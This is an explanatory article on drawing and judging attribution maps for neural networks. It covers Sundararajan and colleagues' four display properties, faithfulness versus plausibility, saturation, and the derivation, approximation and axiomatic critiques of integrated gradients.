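# How to draw and judge attribution maps for neural networks: integrity, coverage, clarity, layer separation and integrated gradients

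## What is an attribution map, and what does its viewer need from it?

An attribution map is a picture that shows which parts of an image raised or lowered a neural network's score for a particular label. The terms *saliency map* and *heatmap* usually mean the same thing. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a model or its training data, and doctors can use them to check an automated reading of a scan against their own. An attribution method gives every pixel a number, and a display procedure then turns the numbers into colours. Most research has gone into the numbers, but the viewer sees only the colours. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) at Google and the health company Verily argued that the display step needs its own principles and proposed four: graphical integrity, coverage, morphological clarity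 and layer separation.

### From a score to a map

An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a score for each label it can assign. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, an introduction from Unofficial Google Data Science, describes a network that scores photographs for 1,000 categories of object. The network gave one photograph a score of 0.99996 for "fireboat". The photograph does show a fireboat, but it also shows jets of water and a bridge, and we can't tell from the score alone which of these produced it.

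For a linear model the question is easy. Suppose a classifier reads an image of only three grey pixels, A, B and C, whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and computes its score for "wolf" as

score = 0.2 + 0.3A − 0.2B + 0.5C.

If A is 1, B is 0.5 and C is 0, the score is 0.4. The *gradient* of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel brightens and the others stay fixed. In this model, it is the pixel's coefficient. To say how much a pixel *contributed*, we also need a reference input, or *baseline*, to compare the image with. The *attribution* of a pixel in this linear model is its gradient times the difference between its brightness in the image and in the baseline.

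| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient | Attribution against a black baseline | Attribution against a white baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| C | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sum | | | +0.2 | −0.4 |

Against black, pixel A raised the score by 0.3 and pixel B lowered it by 0.1. The sum, 0.2, equals the difference between the image's score of 0.4 and the black image's score of 0.2. Against white, pixel C becomes the most important of the three and pixel B changes sign. Both columns are correct because they measure contributions relative to different baselines. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore define an attribution of a prediction F(x) relative to a baseline x′ as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), one for the contribution of each input feature. They reason that people who blame an outcome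 on a cause have in mind what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents that absence. They recommend a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image for object recognition, so that the attributions add up to nearly the whole score.

A deep network has no single coefficient for each pixel, because many nonlinear layers lie between the pixel and the score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) therefore approximates the network as linear near a given image. The score for a class c is then S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient of the score at that image, computed with a single backward pass. The paper's saliency map plots the magnitude of the gradient at each pixel, using the largest value across the channels for a colour image.

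Such a map of the three-pixel image would show C as the brightest pixel, although C contributed nothing relative to black. It would show B as fairly important, without showing that B counts against "wolf". A gradient measures how much a small change in the pixel would move the score, which can differ greatly from the pixel's contribution. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", which is handy but loose. Integrated gradients, the method behind most of the maps in the 2019 paper, addresses the difference between gradient and contribution by adding up gradients along a path from the baseline to the image.

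The last step is to draw the attributions as an image. One common scheme colors positive attributions green and negative ones red, with brightness showing their magnitude. Against a black baseline, pixel A would be green, B would be red and one third as bright, and C would be black.

### From the map to a decision

Sundararajan and colleagues place the map in the middle of a chain. The model makes a prediction, the attribution method scores the pixels, the display turns the scores into a picture, and a person interprets the picture and acts on it. In the settings they consider, the person already has some competence at the task, as an ophthalmologist can grade a retinal photograph without help. They therefore judge success by the combined accuracy of the person and the model, so a map that pleased the doctor without improving the diagnosis would fail.

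They list three reasons why a person may find an explanation hard to understand. First, the model may have reached its prediction in a different way than a person would. For example, one of their own maps highlighted a notch in a photograph of a diseased retina, though a notch is not a sign of the eye disease diabetic retinopathy. They guessed that some makes of camera had photographed a disproportionate number of certain cases, so the notch predicted the diagnosis in the training data. Second, the attribution method may distort the model by giving high scores to pixels that barely affect the prediction. Third, the picture may distort the scores, for instance by leaving a lesion almost black when its attribution was substantial.

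A viewer who sees a bright notch cannot tell from the picture which of these has happened, so a developer cannot tell whether the remedy is better training data, a different attribution method or only a different colour scale. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between faults in the model, faults in the attribution method and artefacts that the test introduced by altering the image. The 2019 paper takes the model and the attributions as given and tries to improve only the picture.

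Judging an attribution map therefore means asking separately whether the scores reflect the model, whether the picture reflects the scores, and whether the viewer draws the right conclusion. For example, if the model does rely on the notch, the scores and the picture may both be accurate, but the viewer can still wrongly dismiss the map as broken.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses two terms that help distinguish these questions. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either quality without the other.

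*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, describes a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. The experimenters trained it on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. A faithful map for this classifier highlights the snow. A person who expects to see a muzzle or ears may well call that map poor and prefer one that neatly outlines the animal's head, even though it would misrepresent what the classifier used.

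The experimenters then showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a feature it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same ten images, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. No comparison group looked at the images a second time without explanations, so the explanations may not account for the whole shift. Still, the shift was large, and it came from maps that highlighted the snow, the "wrong" part of the picture.

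LIME hides patches of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the classifier's output. In the husky experiment, each hidden patch was filled with its own average colour, so a hidden patch of snow was still off-white. *LIMEtree* (2020) reports that black patches give a different explanation of the husky photograph, which casts doubt on the importance of snow in that image. The 60 test images still show directly that the classifier generally depends on light backgrounds, but this does not establish whether a given map is faithful.

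In a controlled experiment, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) showed in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that training can improve the look of a model's attribution maps much more than its accuracy. They pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographs and paired each label with a misleading clue: a type of background, a coloured square in the corner or a tint over the whole image. They gave some models extra training to move attribution onto the clothing. This raised the clothing's share of attribution by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on images with the background removed raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average, but improved the look of the maps less.

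Conversely, maps from models without the extra training could score very well on a test of faithfulness, because they highlighted the coloured square those models relied on. The images were synthetic and the main results come from one fairly small network, so the effect sizes may not carry over to medical scans. But the separation itself is hard to dispute, because the experimenters planted the clues and could measure how much each model depended on them.

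People therefore cannot establish that a map is faithful by inspecting it and approving of it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of user studies of attribution maps, with the example of a tumour classifier whose positive training scans all carry a small cross at the bottom. A correct map would highlight the cross, but a user would rate that map poorly.

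Better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, because sensible-looking explanations would accompany the correct answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlighting about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it unproductive to ask whether a method is faithful without qualification, because any explanation simplifies the model and will fail somewhere. They would prefer a graded measure of whether a method is faithful enough for a given task, but researchers have yet to agree on one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different stand-in measures can lead to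 different conclusions.

### Maps that people ignore and maps that flatter them

The display can go wrong in two opposite ways, and Sundararajan and colleagues borrow terms for them from research on automation. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley use *misuse* to mean over-reliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the under-use of automated aids. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues note in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001) that research has often found both.

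An attribution map cluttered with faint dots takes effort to read, and a busy doctor may stop consulting it. Even faithful attributions then contribute nothing to the diagnosis. There is some evidence that such maps irritate doctors, though not that doctors stop using them. When seven radiologists assessed five saliency maps for a muscle disease in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), none agreed that the maps were specific, and their complaints included incomplete coverage.

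Cleaning up an attribution map too much can lead to misuse. Suppose a designer adjusts the display until it shows only the features that doctors consider important. The notch disappears, the lesions remain, and the doctor concludes that the model saw what she saw. This invites *confirmation bias*, which *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a paper on AI assistance in pathology, describes as selectively seeking and taking in information that strengthens an existing belief while disregarding evidence against it. The same paper warns that a colleague's agreement can raise confidence in a diagnosis that may be wrong. A map adjusted to match the doctor's expectations could do the same. It would do the most harm when the model and the doctor had reached their conclusions for different reasons, because those are the cases in which a second opinion is worth having.

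The 2019 paper argues for these dangers but does not measure how often they occur. There is evidence that persuasive explanations mislead clinicians, though the clearest example here concerns written explanations. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large user study that simulated clinical decision support, compared them with saliency maps and found that the written explanations led to severe over-reliance. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, since an explanation can convince people even when the model is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. Map designers cannot avoid plausibility altogether, because viewers have to be able to read the map. Sundararajan and colleagues aim to reduce clutter without causing confirmation bias.

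### The four properties and where they come from

An attribution map has graphical integrity if it shows attributions in their true proportions and with their signs. The idea comes from Edward Tufte, who wrote about displaying quantitative information. He argued that the size of a graphic element should be directly proportional to the number it represents. He measured violations by dividing the size of an effect in the graphic by its size in the data, as datavis.ca's *The Lie Factor* explains.

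Coverage means that a large share of the important features is visible. This is the only property Sundararajan and colleagues introduced themselves. They did so after finding that a few pixels have very large attributions, while most of the total is spread across many pixels with small ones. If brightness is strictly proportional to attribution, those many pixels are too dark to see.

Morphological clarity means the highlighted features have clear shapes and little visual noise. The idea comes from image processing, where morphological operations fill small holes in a shape and remove stray specks.

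Layer separation means that the viewer can see both the original image and the attributions drawn on it. This idea also comes from Tufte, in his advice on relating layers of information to one another.

Graphical integrity and coverage concern how well the picture matches the scores, while clarity and separation concern what the viewer can understand from the picture. A map could satisfy all four and still explain the prediction wrongly, because none of them concerns whether the scores reflect the model. The four can also conflict. Drawing scores in strict proportion reduces coverage, and making a map clearer can make it less accurate about the model. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a model may rely on a texture that looks like noise, so tidying the map may remove evidence the viewer needs. They suggest keeping the tidying operation as a separate control.

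## Why was integrated gradients invented, and how does it work?

Integrated gradients was invented to fix a flaw in the plain gradient map. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) tried that map on Inception, a 22-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Inception gave one photograph a score of 0.9938 for "reflex camera". At each pixel, they added up the magnitudes of the gradients for the three colour channels, then dimmed the pixels with low totals. Most of the pixels that stayed bright were to the left of the camera or above it.

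Inception might really have used those areas, for reasons a person would not guess, or the gradient might be a poor measure of importance. To find out which, the experimenters blacked out parts of the image to the left of and above the camera and ran the network again. The top label was still "reflex camera", and its score rose slightly, to 0.9966. Most of the pixels with high gradients were still outside the camera in the altered image. The experimenters concluded that the gradient was a poor measure of importance.

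The test shows that Inception could recognise the camera without those areas. It is weaker evidence that they had contributed nothing, because a score so close to its maximum of 1 could stay high even without some pixels that had helped.

### Saturation

The experimenters traced the problem to *saturation*, where a network's output flattens near an input. Suppose an image contains far more evidence of a camera than is needed for a high camera score. Brightening the lens slightly barely changes the score, so the lens pixels have gradients near zero, even if the score would collapse without them. The map still has bright areas because it shows only how large each gradient is relative to the others, so it highlights the largest of the tiny gradients.

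To see how common saturation is, they took 30 random ImageNet images and multiplied their pixel values by a factor α, raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The score for the top label flattened in all 30 cases, and for most images it did so by about α = 0.2. It flattened even for images whose final score was well below 1.

The raw scores also levelled off, and so did the activity of the intermediate layers, so the cause was not the *softmax* alone, the last step of the network, which squeezes raw scores into probabilities between 0 and 1. Once α passed 0.6, the pattern of activity in the deepest of these layers was almost the same as for the full image. This surprised the experimenters, because saturated gradients can stop a network from training well, so an accurate network might be expected to have few of them. They guessed that features saturate only after the network has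 learned them adequately.

Saturation can also stop the gradients times the brightnesses from adding up to the change in score. In the three-pixel linear model, they added up to the whole change from the black image's score. Unofficial Google Data Science computed the same sum for the fireboat photograph and got 0.000046, although the score was nearly 1.

### Interior gradients

If the score rises mostly while the image is still dark, the gradients of the dark images should be the ones that matter. Sundararajan and colleagues called the gradients of all these scaled copies *interior gradients*. For the camera photograph, the pixels on the camera dominated at low α, and the area above it became more important as α increased. The gradients were much larger at low α and nearly zero at high α.

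A viewer could not see this last fact in the pictures because each had its own brightness scale. Unofficial Google Data Science points out that the last few would look nearly black on a common scale. Adding up the gradients before drawing them avoids this problem, since the dark images then count for more. Integrated gradients does this, then multiplies each pixel's total by the pixel's change from the baseline.

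In 2016 they tested the result against the plain gradient in two ways. The first test ranked the pixels of an image by each method and blacked out the top 5,000, a tenth of the image, in batches of 100. Over 150 random images, blacking out the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest produced the larger average fall in the score. But they noted that images with thousands of missing pixels look unnatural, so the score might fall only because the network had never seen anything like them. The test also favored integrated gradients, which multiplies by brightness and so never ranks a black pixel highly. The plain gradient can rank black pixels highly, and blacking those out has no effect on the score.

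The second test used 100 images on which people had drawn a box around the object. Integrated gradients placed a larger share of its attribution inside the box on 82 of them, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. But a network may have good reason to use what lies outside the box. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the method also highlighted the leaf, which can be a useful clue because butterflies sit on leaves. A method could therefore score better on this test by leaving out context that the network really uses.

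The experimenters admitted that they had also spent a lot of time "eyeballing" maps, which they called "prone to interpretation and cherry-picking". Their most convincing evidence came from a different kind of network, which predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein. In one version, integrated gradients gave several carbon atoms in a molecule exactly the same attribution, 0.0043, although they were bonded to different atoms. The experimenters traced this to the network's design, which people could check without relying on the attributions. Its single convolution layer had not fully combined information about atoms with information about bonds, so atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds had to contribute identically.

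### From tests to axioms

Such checks are rarely available for an image classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues had no test that could separate an attribution method's faults from those of the model or the altered images, so they started their 2017 paper from *axioms*, properties that they thought every attribution method should have.

Both papers still print maps from integrated gradients beside gradient maps, and say that the integrated gradients maps better reflect the "distinctive features" of the image. The 2016 paper used the gradient alone for comparison, and the 2017 paper used the gradient multiplied by the image. These comparisons are evidence only that the maps look plausible.

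The first axiom is *sensitivity*. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, and the network gives them different scores, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The gradient fails this requirement on a network with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in image networks, replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). As x rises from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, f climbs from 0 to 1 until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, and a method that relies on it attributes nothing to x, although only x changed.

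Two other methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, fail for a different reason. Both pass a signal backwards from the score to the pixels and discard it at a ReLU wherever it is negative. Take the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

When x₁ is 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0. The signal that reaches x₂ is negative, so both methods discard it and give x₂ zero attribution. LIME doesn't guarantee sensitivity either, because the region it samples around the input may lie entirely in the flat part of the function.

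The second axiom, *implementation invariance*, requires that two networks receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every input, however their layers are arranged. A network can often represent the same function with different sets of weights, and chance may decide which set training finds, so an explanation of the function shouldn't depend on which set it is.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) violate this axiom. Both avoid flat regions by taking large steps. At each stage of the network, DeepLIFT replaces the gradient with a ratio: the change in the stage's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in what went into it. Once several features are involved, the final attributions can depend on how the designer divided the calculation into stages. Consider a second network,

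g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

It always gives the same output as f. The two could differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both outputs are 0. Both outputs rise from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

- In f, the sum inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, a change of 2, while the output changes by only 1. The outer ReLU therefore halves each contribution, and DeepLIFT gives x₁ half of 3 and x₂ half of −1: 1.5 and −0.5.
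- In g, the inner ReLU turns a change of 3 in x₁ into a change of 2, and the outer ReLU passes everything on. DeepLIFT gives 2 and −1.

Both pairs add up to 1, so you can't detect the problem from the totals. Gradients of the whole function don't have this problem, because they depend only on how the output responds to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method that keeps this advantage and, like DeepLIFT, uses information from beyond the flat region around the input.

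### The formula

Integrated gradients takes the gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages these gradients, and multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a black baseline, the points on the line are the darkened images from the 2016 experiment. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and x changes by 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in the output. The method gives 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for both of the equivalent networks above.

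*Completeness* means that the attributions always add up to the difference between the score of the input and the score of the baseline. The proof takes a few lines. Let h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the score at a point on the line, so that h(0) = F(x′) and h(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. The left side becomes h(1) − h(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). On the right, each term becomes IGᵢ(x), so

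Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient does not exist. A line normally crosses only finitely many of them, so we can apply the argument to each stretch between kinks and add up the results.

Sensitivity follows because, if only one feature differs between the baseline and the input, the unchanged features get zero attribution and the changed one must receive the whole difference in output.

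In an example from the 2016 paper, a language model predicting the next word after "the shareholders claimed more" gave "than" a probability of 0.5307. The gradient score for "more" was −0.0009, which would suggest that the word barely mattered and slightly lowered the probability of "than". Integrated gradients gave "more" 0.6609, and the attributions of the four words added up to 0.5322, close to the predicted probability.

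Three further axioms complete the 2017 argument:

- *Dummy*: a feature on which the network's output does not depend gets zero. (The 2017 paper treats this as a second part of sensitivity.)
- *Linearity*: if a network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two other networks, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

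The path from baseline to input need not be straight. For instance, one could brighten the left half of an image first, then the right half, and add up the gradients along the way. Methods that add up gradients along a path are called *path methods*, and all of them satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues relied on a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004, according to which only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together. They then proved that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry. Later authors have disputed how much these uniqueness results establish, and the choice of baseline remains contested.

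### How many steps are enough?

Nobody can evaluate the gradient at every point on a line for a large network, so in practice people use a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m.

The 2017 paper reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. Completeness implies that m is too small if the attributions don't add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′).

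A network with two inputs shows the check at work. Let

F(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂),

and move from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1. Both gradients are 1 as long as x₁ + x₂ is below 1, and 0 beyond that. At the input both are 0, so the gradient alone gives neither feature any credit. On the straight line, x₁ and x₂ both equal α, so the gradients are 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The exact attribution is 0.5 for each feature.

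| Steps | Points with a gradient of 1 | Attribution of each feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| Exact integral | | 0.5 | 1 |

With one step, the formula reduces to the gradient at the input times the change in each feature. With five steps, the points lie at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and only the first two fall on the slope. The total is then 0.8, which fails the check because it is 20% below the required 1. With 101 steps, the shortfall is about 1%.

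However, attributions can pass this check and still be wrong, because errors in different features can cancel. Take F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 0.5) + max(x₂, 0.5) with the same baseline and input. The output depends on x₁ only during the first half of the line and on x₂ only during the second, and the exact attributions are again 0.5 each. Five steps give 0.4 and 0.6, and a single step gives 0 and 1. Both pairs add up to the correct total of 1.

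Sotoudeh and Thakur showed that this happens in real networks in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). In a ReLU network, the line from baseline to input splits into segments with a constant gradient, so one gradient per segment is enough to compute the integral exactly. They computed exact attributions for three networks that classify small photographs, then compared them with approximations that used just enough steps to satisfy the completeness check. The average errors for the three networks were 24%, 25% and 45%.

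Getting reliably within 5% of the exact values took 137 to 269 steps on average, depending on the network, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. The *trapezoidal rule*, which counts the two end points of the line at half weight, needed 92 to 223. It gives exactly 0.5 with five steps in the two-input example. On some images in the experiment, however, it was less accurate than the simpler sums. These networks were small, so the step counts are a poor guide to other networks, but the warning about the check applies to networks of any size.

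More strongly nonlinear networks need more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system in 2017. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies the method to a language model, used 512 points for most comparisons and 2,048 for the few others. Each point requires its own gradient calculation, so computation grows in proportion to the number of points.

### Does it escape saturation?

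The reasoning behind integrated gradients suggests that its attributions come mainly from the part of the line where the score rises. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested this on 2,500 ImageNet images in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. They cut each line at the point where the score had completed 90% of its rise and computed the attributions from each part separately. For Inception-v3, a later version of the network in the camera experiment, that point came at α = 0.28 on average, so most of the line was saturated.

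By completeness, the attributions from the saturated part add up to only 10% of the total, but their overall magnitude was about 2.5 times that of the attributions from the rising part. This is possible because large positive and negative attributions cancel in the sum, though not on the map, where each pixel appears separately. As a result, the full attributions resembled those from the saturated part (cosine similarity 0.88, where 1 means identical proportions) more than those from the rising part (0.63). Two other image networks showed the same pattern less strongly.

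The saturated part also produced noisier maps and did worse on a test that removed pixels in order of attribution. So integrated gradients recovers the credit that the plain gradient misses, but it can carry much of the saturated gradients' noise into the final map. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the score and the gradient's size along the line before relying on the attributions, and propose a variant that leaves out the saturated part.

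Their experiment used the network's raw scores, whereas the 2016 and 2017 papers mostly explained probabilities. When a network assigns a label the probability p, the softmax multiplies the gradient of that label's raw score by p(1 − p). For the reflex camera, with p at 0.9938, that factor is about 0.006, so the softmax shrinks the saturated gradients to almost nothing. For a label with a probability of 0.5, the factor is 0.25 along the whole flat stretch, and much more of the noise remains. Anyone comparing two maps should therefore first check whether each one explains a raw score or a probability.

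### A formula from economics

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley described the formula in 1974, in their book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, and economists have used it to divide the cost of a joint project among the participants. Each participant's demand corresponds to a feature, and the total cost corresponds to the score. Economists require the shares to add up to exactly the total cost. They call this requirement *budget balance*, and it corresponds to completeness.

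Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, adapted this way of sharing a cost to explain a change. In their example, a firm buys a part from abroad, and its spending is the number of units times the foreign price times the exchange rate. Spending rises from 4 to 90 from one quarter to the next, and the firm wants to know how much of the increase of 86 is due to each factor.

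| Factor | Before | After | Gradient at the end × change | Average gradient along the line × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units bought | 4 | 5 | 18 | 8.6 |
| Foreign price | 1 | 12 | 82.5 | 62.3 |
| Exchange rate | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 15.1 |
| Total | | | 130.5 | 86 |

The gradient at the end attributes an increase of 130.5 to the three factors, but the actual increase was only 86. The total is too high because each change is calculated as though the other two factors had been at their final, higher levels all along. Measuring the slope at only one point causes this error, and it also caused the gradient to account for far too little with the saturated image network. The Aumann–Shapley method averages the gradient along the whole line, which gives shares that add up to 86. This is the same calculation as integrated gradients, with the earlier quarter as the baseline.

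Moving from cost sharing to attribution required two changes. Cost sharing starts from zero demand, while an attribution can start from any baseline. An attribution can also be negative, because a pixel can count against a label, though a negative cost share wouldn't make sense. Sun and Sundararajan had in mind functions that people already understand, such as an advertiser's spending, the return on a portfolio or the points a basketball team scores. Each variable in those functions means something by itself, so a manager can judge whether its share is reasonable, but few people can judge a single pixel's share because a pixel means very little by itself.

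Sundararajan and colleagues also considered an alternative from economics, the Shapley–Shubik method. It switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, and averages each feature's effect on the output over every possible order. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the number of orders is the factorial of 10,000, and even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. The switching also creates images that combine parts of the input and the baseline, which may be unlike anything in the training data. The researchers preferred integrated gradients partly because it needs only a few hundred gradient calculations, all on images that differ from the original only in brightness.

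### Recent uses

In 2025 and 2026, researchers used integrated gradients on language models as well as images, often to study a model's internal components. A common aim is to find a *circuit*, the set of components responsible for a particular behaviour. Edge attribution patching uses a single gradient to estimate how the output would change if a component's activity were replaced with its activity on an altered prompt. Saturation can make this estimate far too small for an important component, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) explain. A variant called EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient along the line between the two prompts, using the formula in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, includes this variant, and *MINAR* (2026) extends it to networks that process graphs. Attributing an output to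 the words of a prompt has proved harder. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models when the baseline is a row of zeros, because points near that baseline have large gradients yet are unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using a model that learns by filling in masked words, so the mask can serve as the baseline. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also masks the prompt, and uses completeness to divide the prompt's total effect among its words at each stage of writing.

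## Do the axioms justify integrated gradients?

The axioms rule out several rival methods, but they don't single out integrated gradients, contrary to what its inventors claimed in 2017. Researchers have since found a counterexample to each of the two steps in the argument for that claim. They have also repaired the argument by adding axioms that a reasonable person could reject.

### The argument in two steps

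Sundararajan and colleagues first used Friedman's theorem to narrow the field to path methods, and then used symmetry to choose the path.

For example, take F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Swapping the features never changes the output, so by symmetry each should get half of the increase of 1. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path, and that of x₂ is the area above it within the unit square. The straight diagonal therefore gives each feature 1/2, while the curve x₂ = x₁² gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂.

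A path that weaves across the diagonal could also split this area equally. The 2017 proof rules out such paths with another symmetric function, whose output changes only while one feature is larger than the other. The two attributions are then unequal, so the path fails the symmetry requirement.

### A counterexample to each step

The second step has a gap because symmetry only applies to features that have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. Lerma and Lucas proved that two such features must have equal values at every point on the path. Symmetry places no such restriction on features whose values differ in the baseline or the input.

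Suppose a path starts from a black image and each pixel's timing depends on its final brightness, with the pixels that end up brightest lagging behind at first. Two pixels with the same final brightness match at every moment, so this rule preserves symmetry. Yet the path is curved for any image with more than one level of brightness above black. Lerma and Lucas's counterexample similarly bends the path when two features have different values. They call it artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines without a justification. Other researchers thought they had one. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) both use curved paths that depend on the network, and offer proofs that their paths preserve symmetry.

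Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) explain in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the first step fails because Friedman's theorem is about sharing costs. In his setting, higher demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. But attributions can be negative, and paths that double back then also satisfy the theorem's four axioms: implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness.

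For example, a path for F = x₁x₂ from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (0.5, 1) could raise x₁ to 1, then raise x₂ to 1, then lower x₁ to 0.5. The first step doesn't change the output, because x₂ is still 0. The second raises the output by 1, which is attributed to x₂, and the third lowers it by 0.5, which is attributed to x₁. The attributions add up to the correct total of 0.5, but the one for x₁ is negative even though raising x₁ never lowers the output. This cannot happen on a path where each feature moves in only one direction, or in an average of such paths.

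Lundstrom and colleagues did not settle whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths that may double back.

### The repairs

They fix this by adding an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative attribution if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. They proved that a method satisfies this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it averages attributions over one-way paths.

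The proof uses Friedman's theorem, which applies to functions that never decrease. Adding a steep enough linear function to a smooth network gives a sum that meets this condition. By linearity, we can then subtract the linear function's attributions to get the network's. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along the kinks.

This still leaves infinitely many methods. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four ways to narrow them down to integrated gradients.

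| General axioms | Further requirements that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | A single one-way path, symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity | Affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | Symmetric monotonicity |
| None | A fixed rule for products of powers, continuity |

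*Affine scale invariance* means that changing a feature's units doesn't change its attribution. A temperature should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. This closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. We can change the units so that every feature that differs from the baseline runs from 0 to 1. These features then have equal values at both ends, so symmetry forces them to move together along the diagonal. When we change the units back, the diagonal becomes the straight line from baseline to input.

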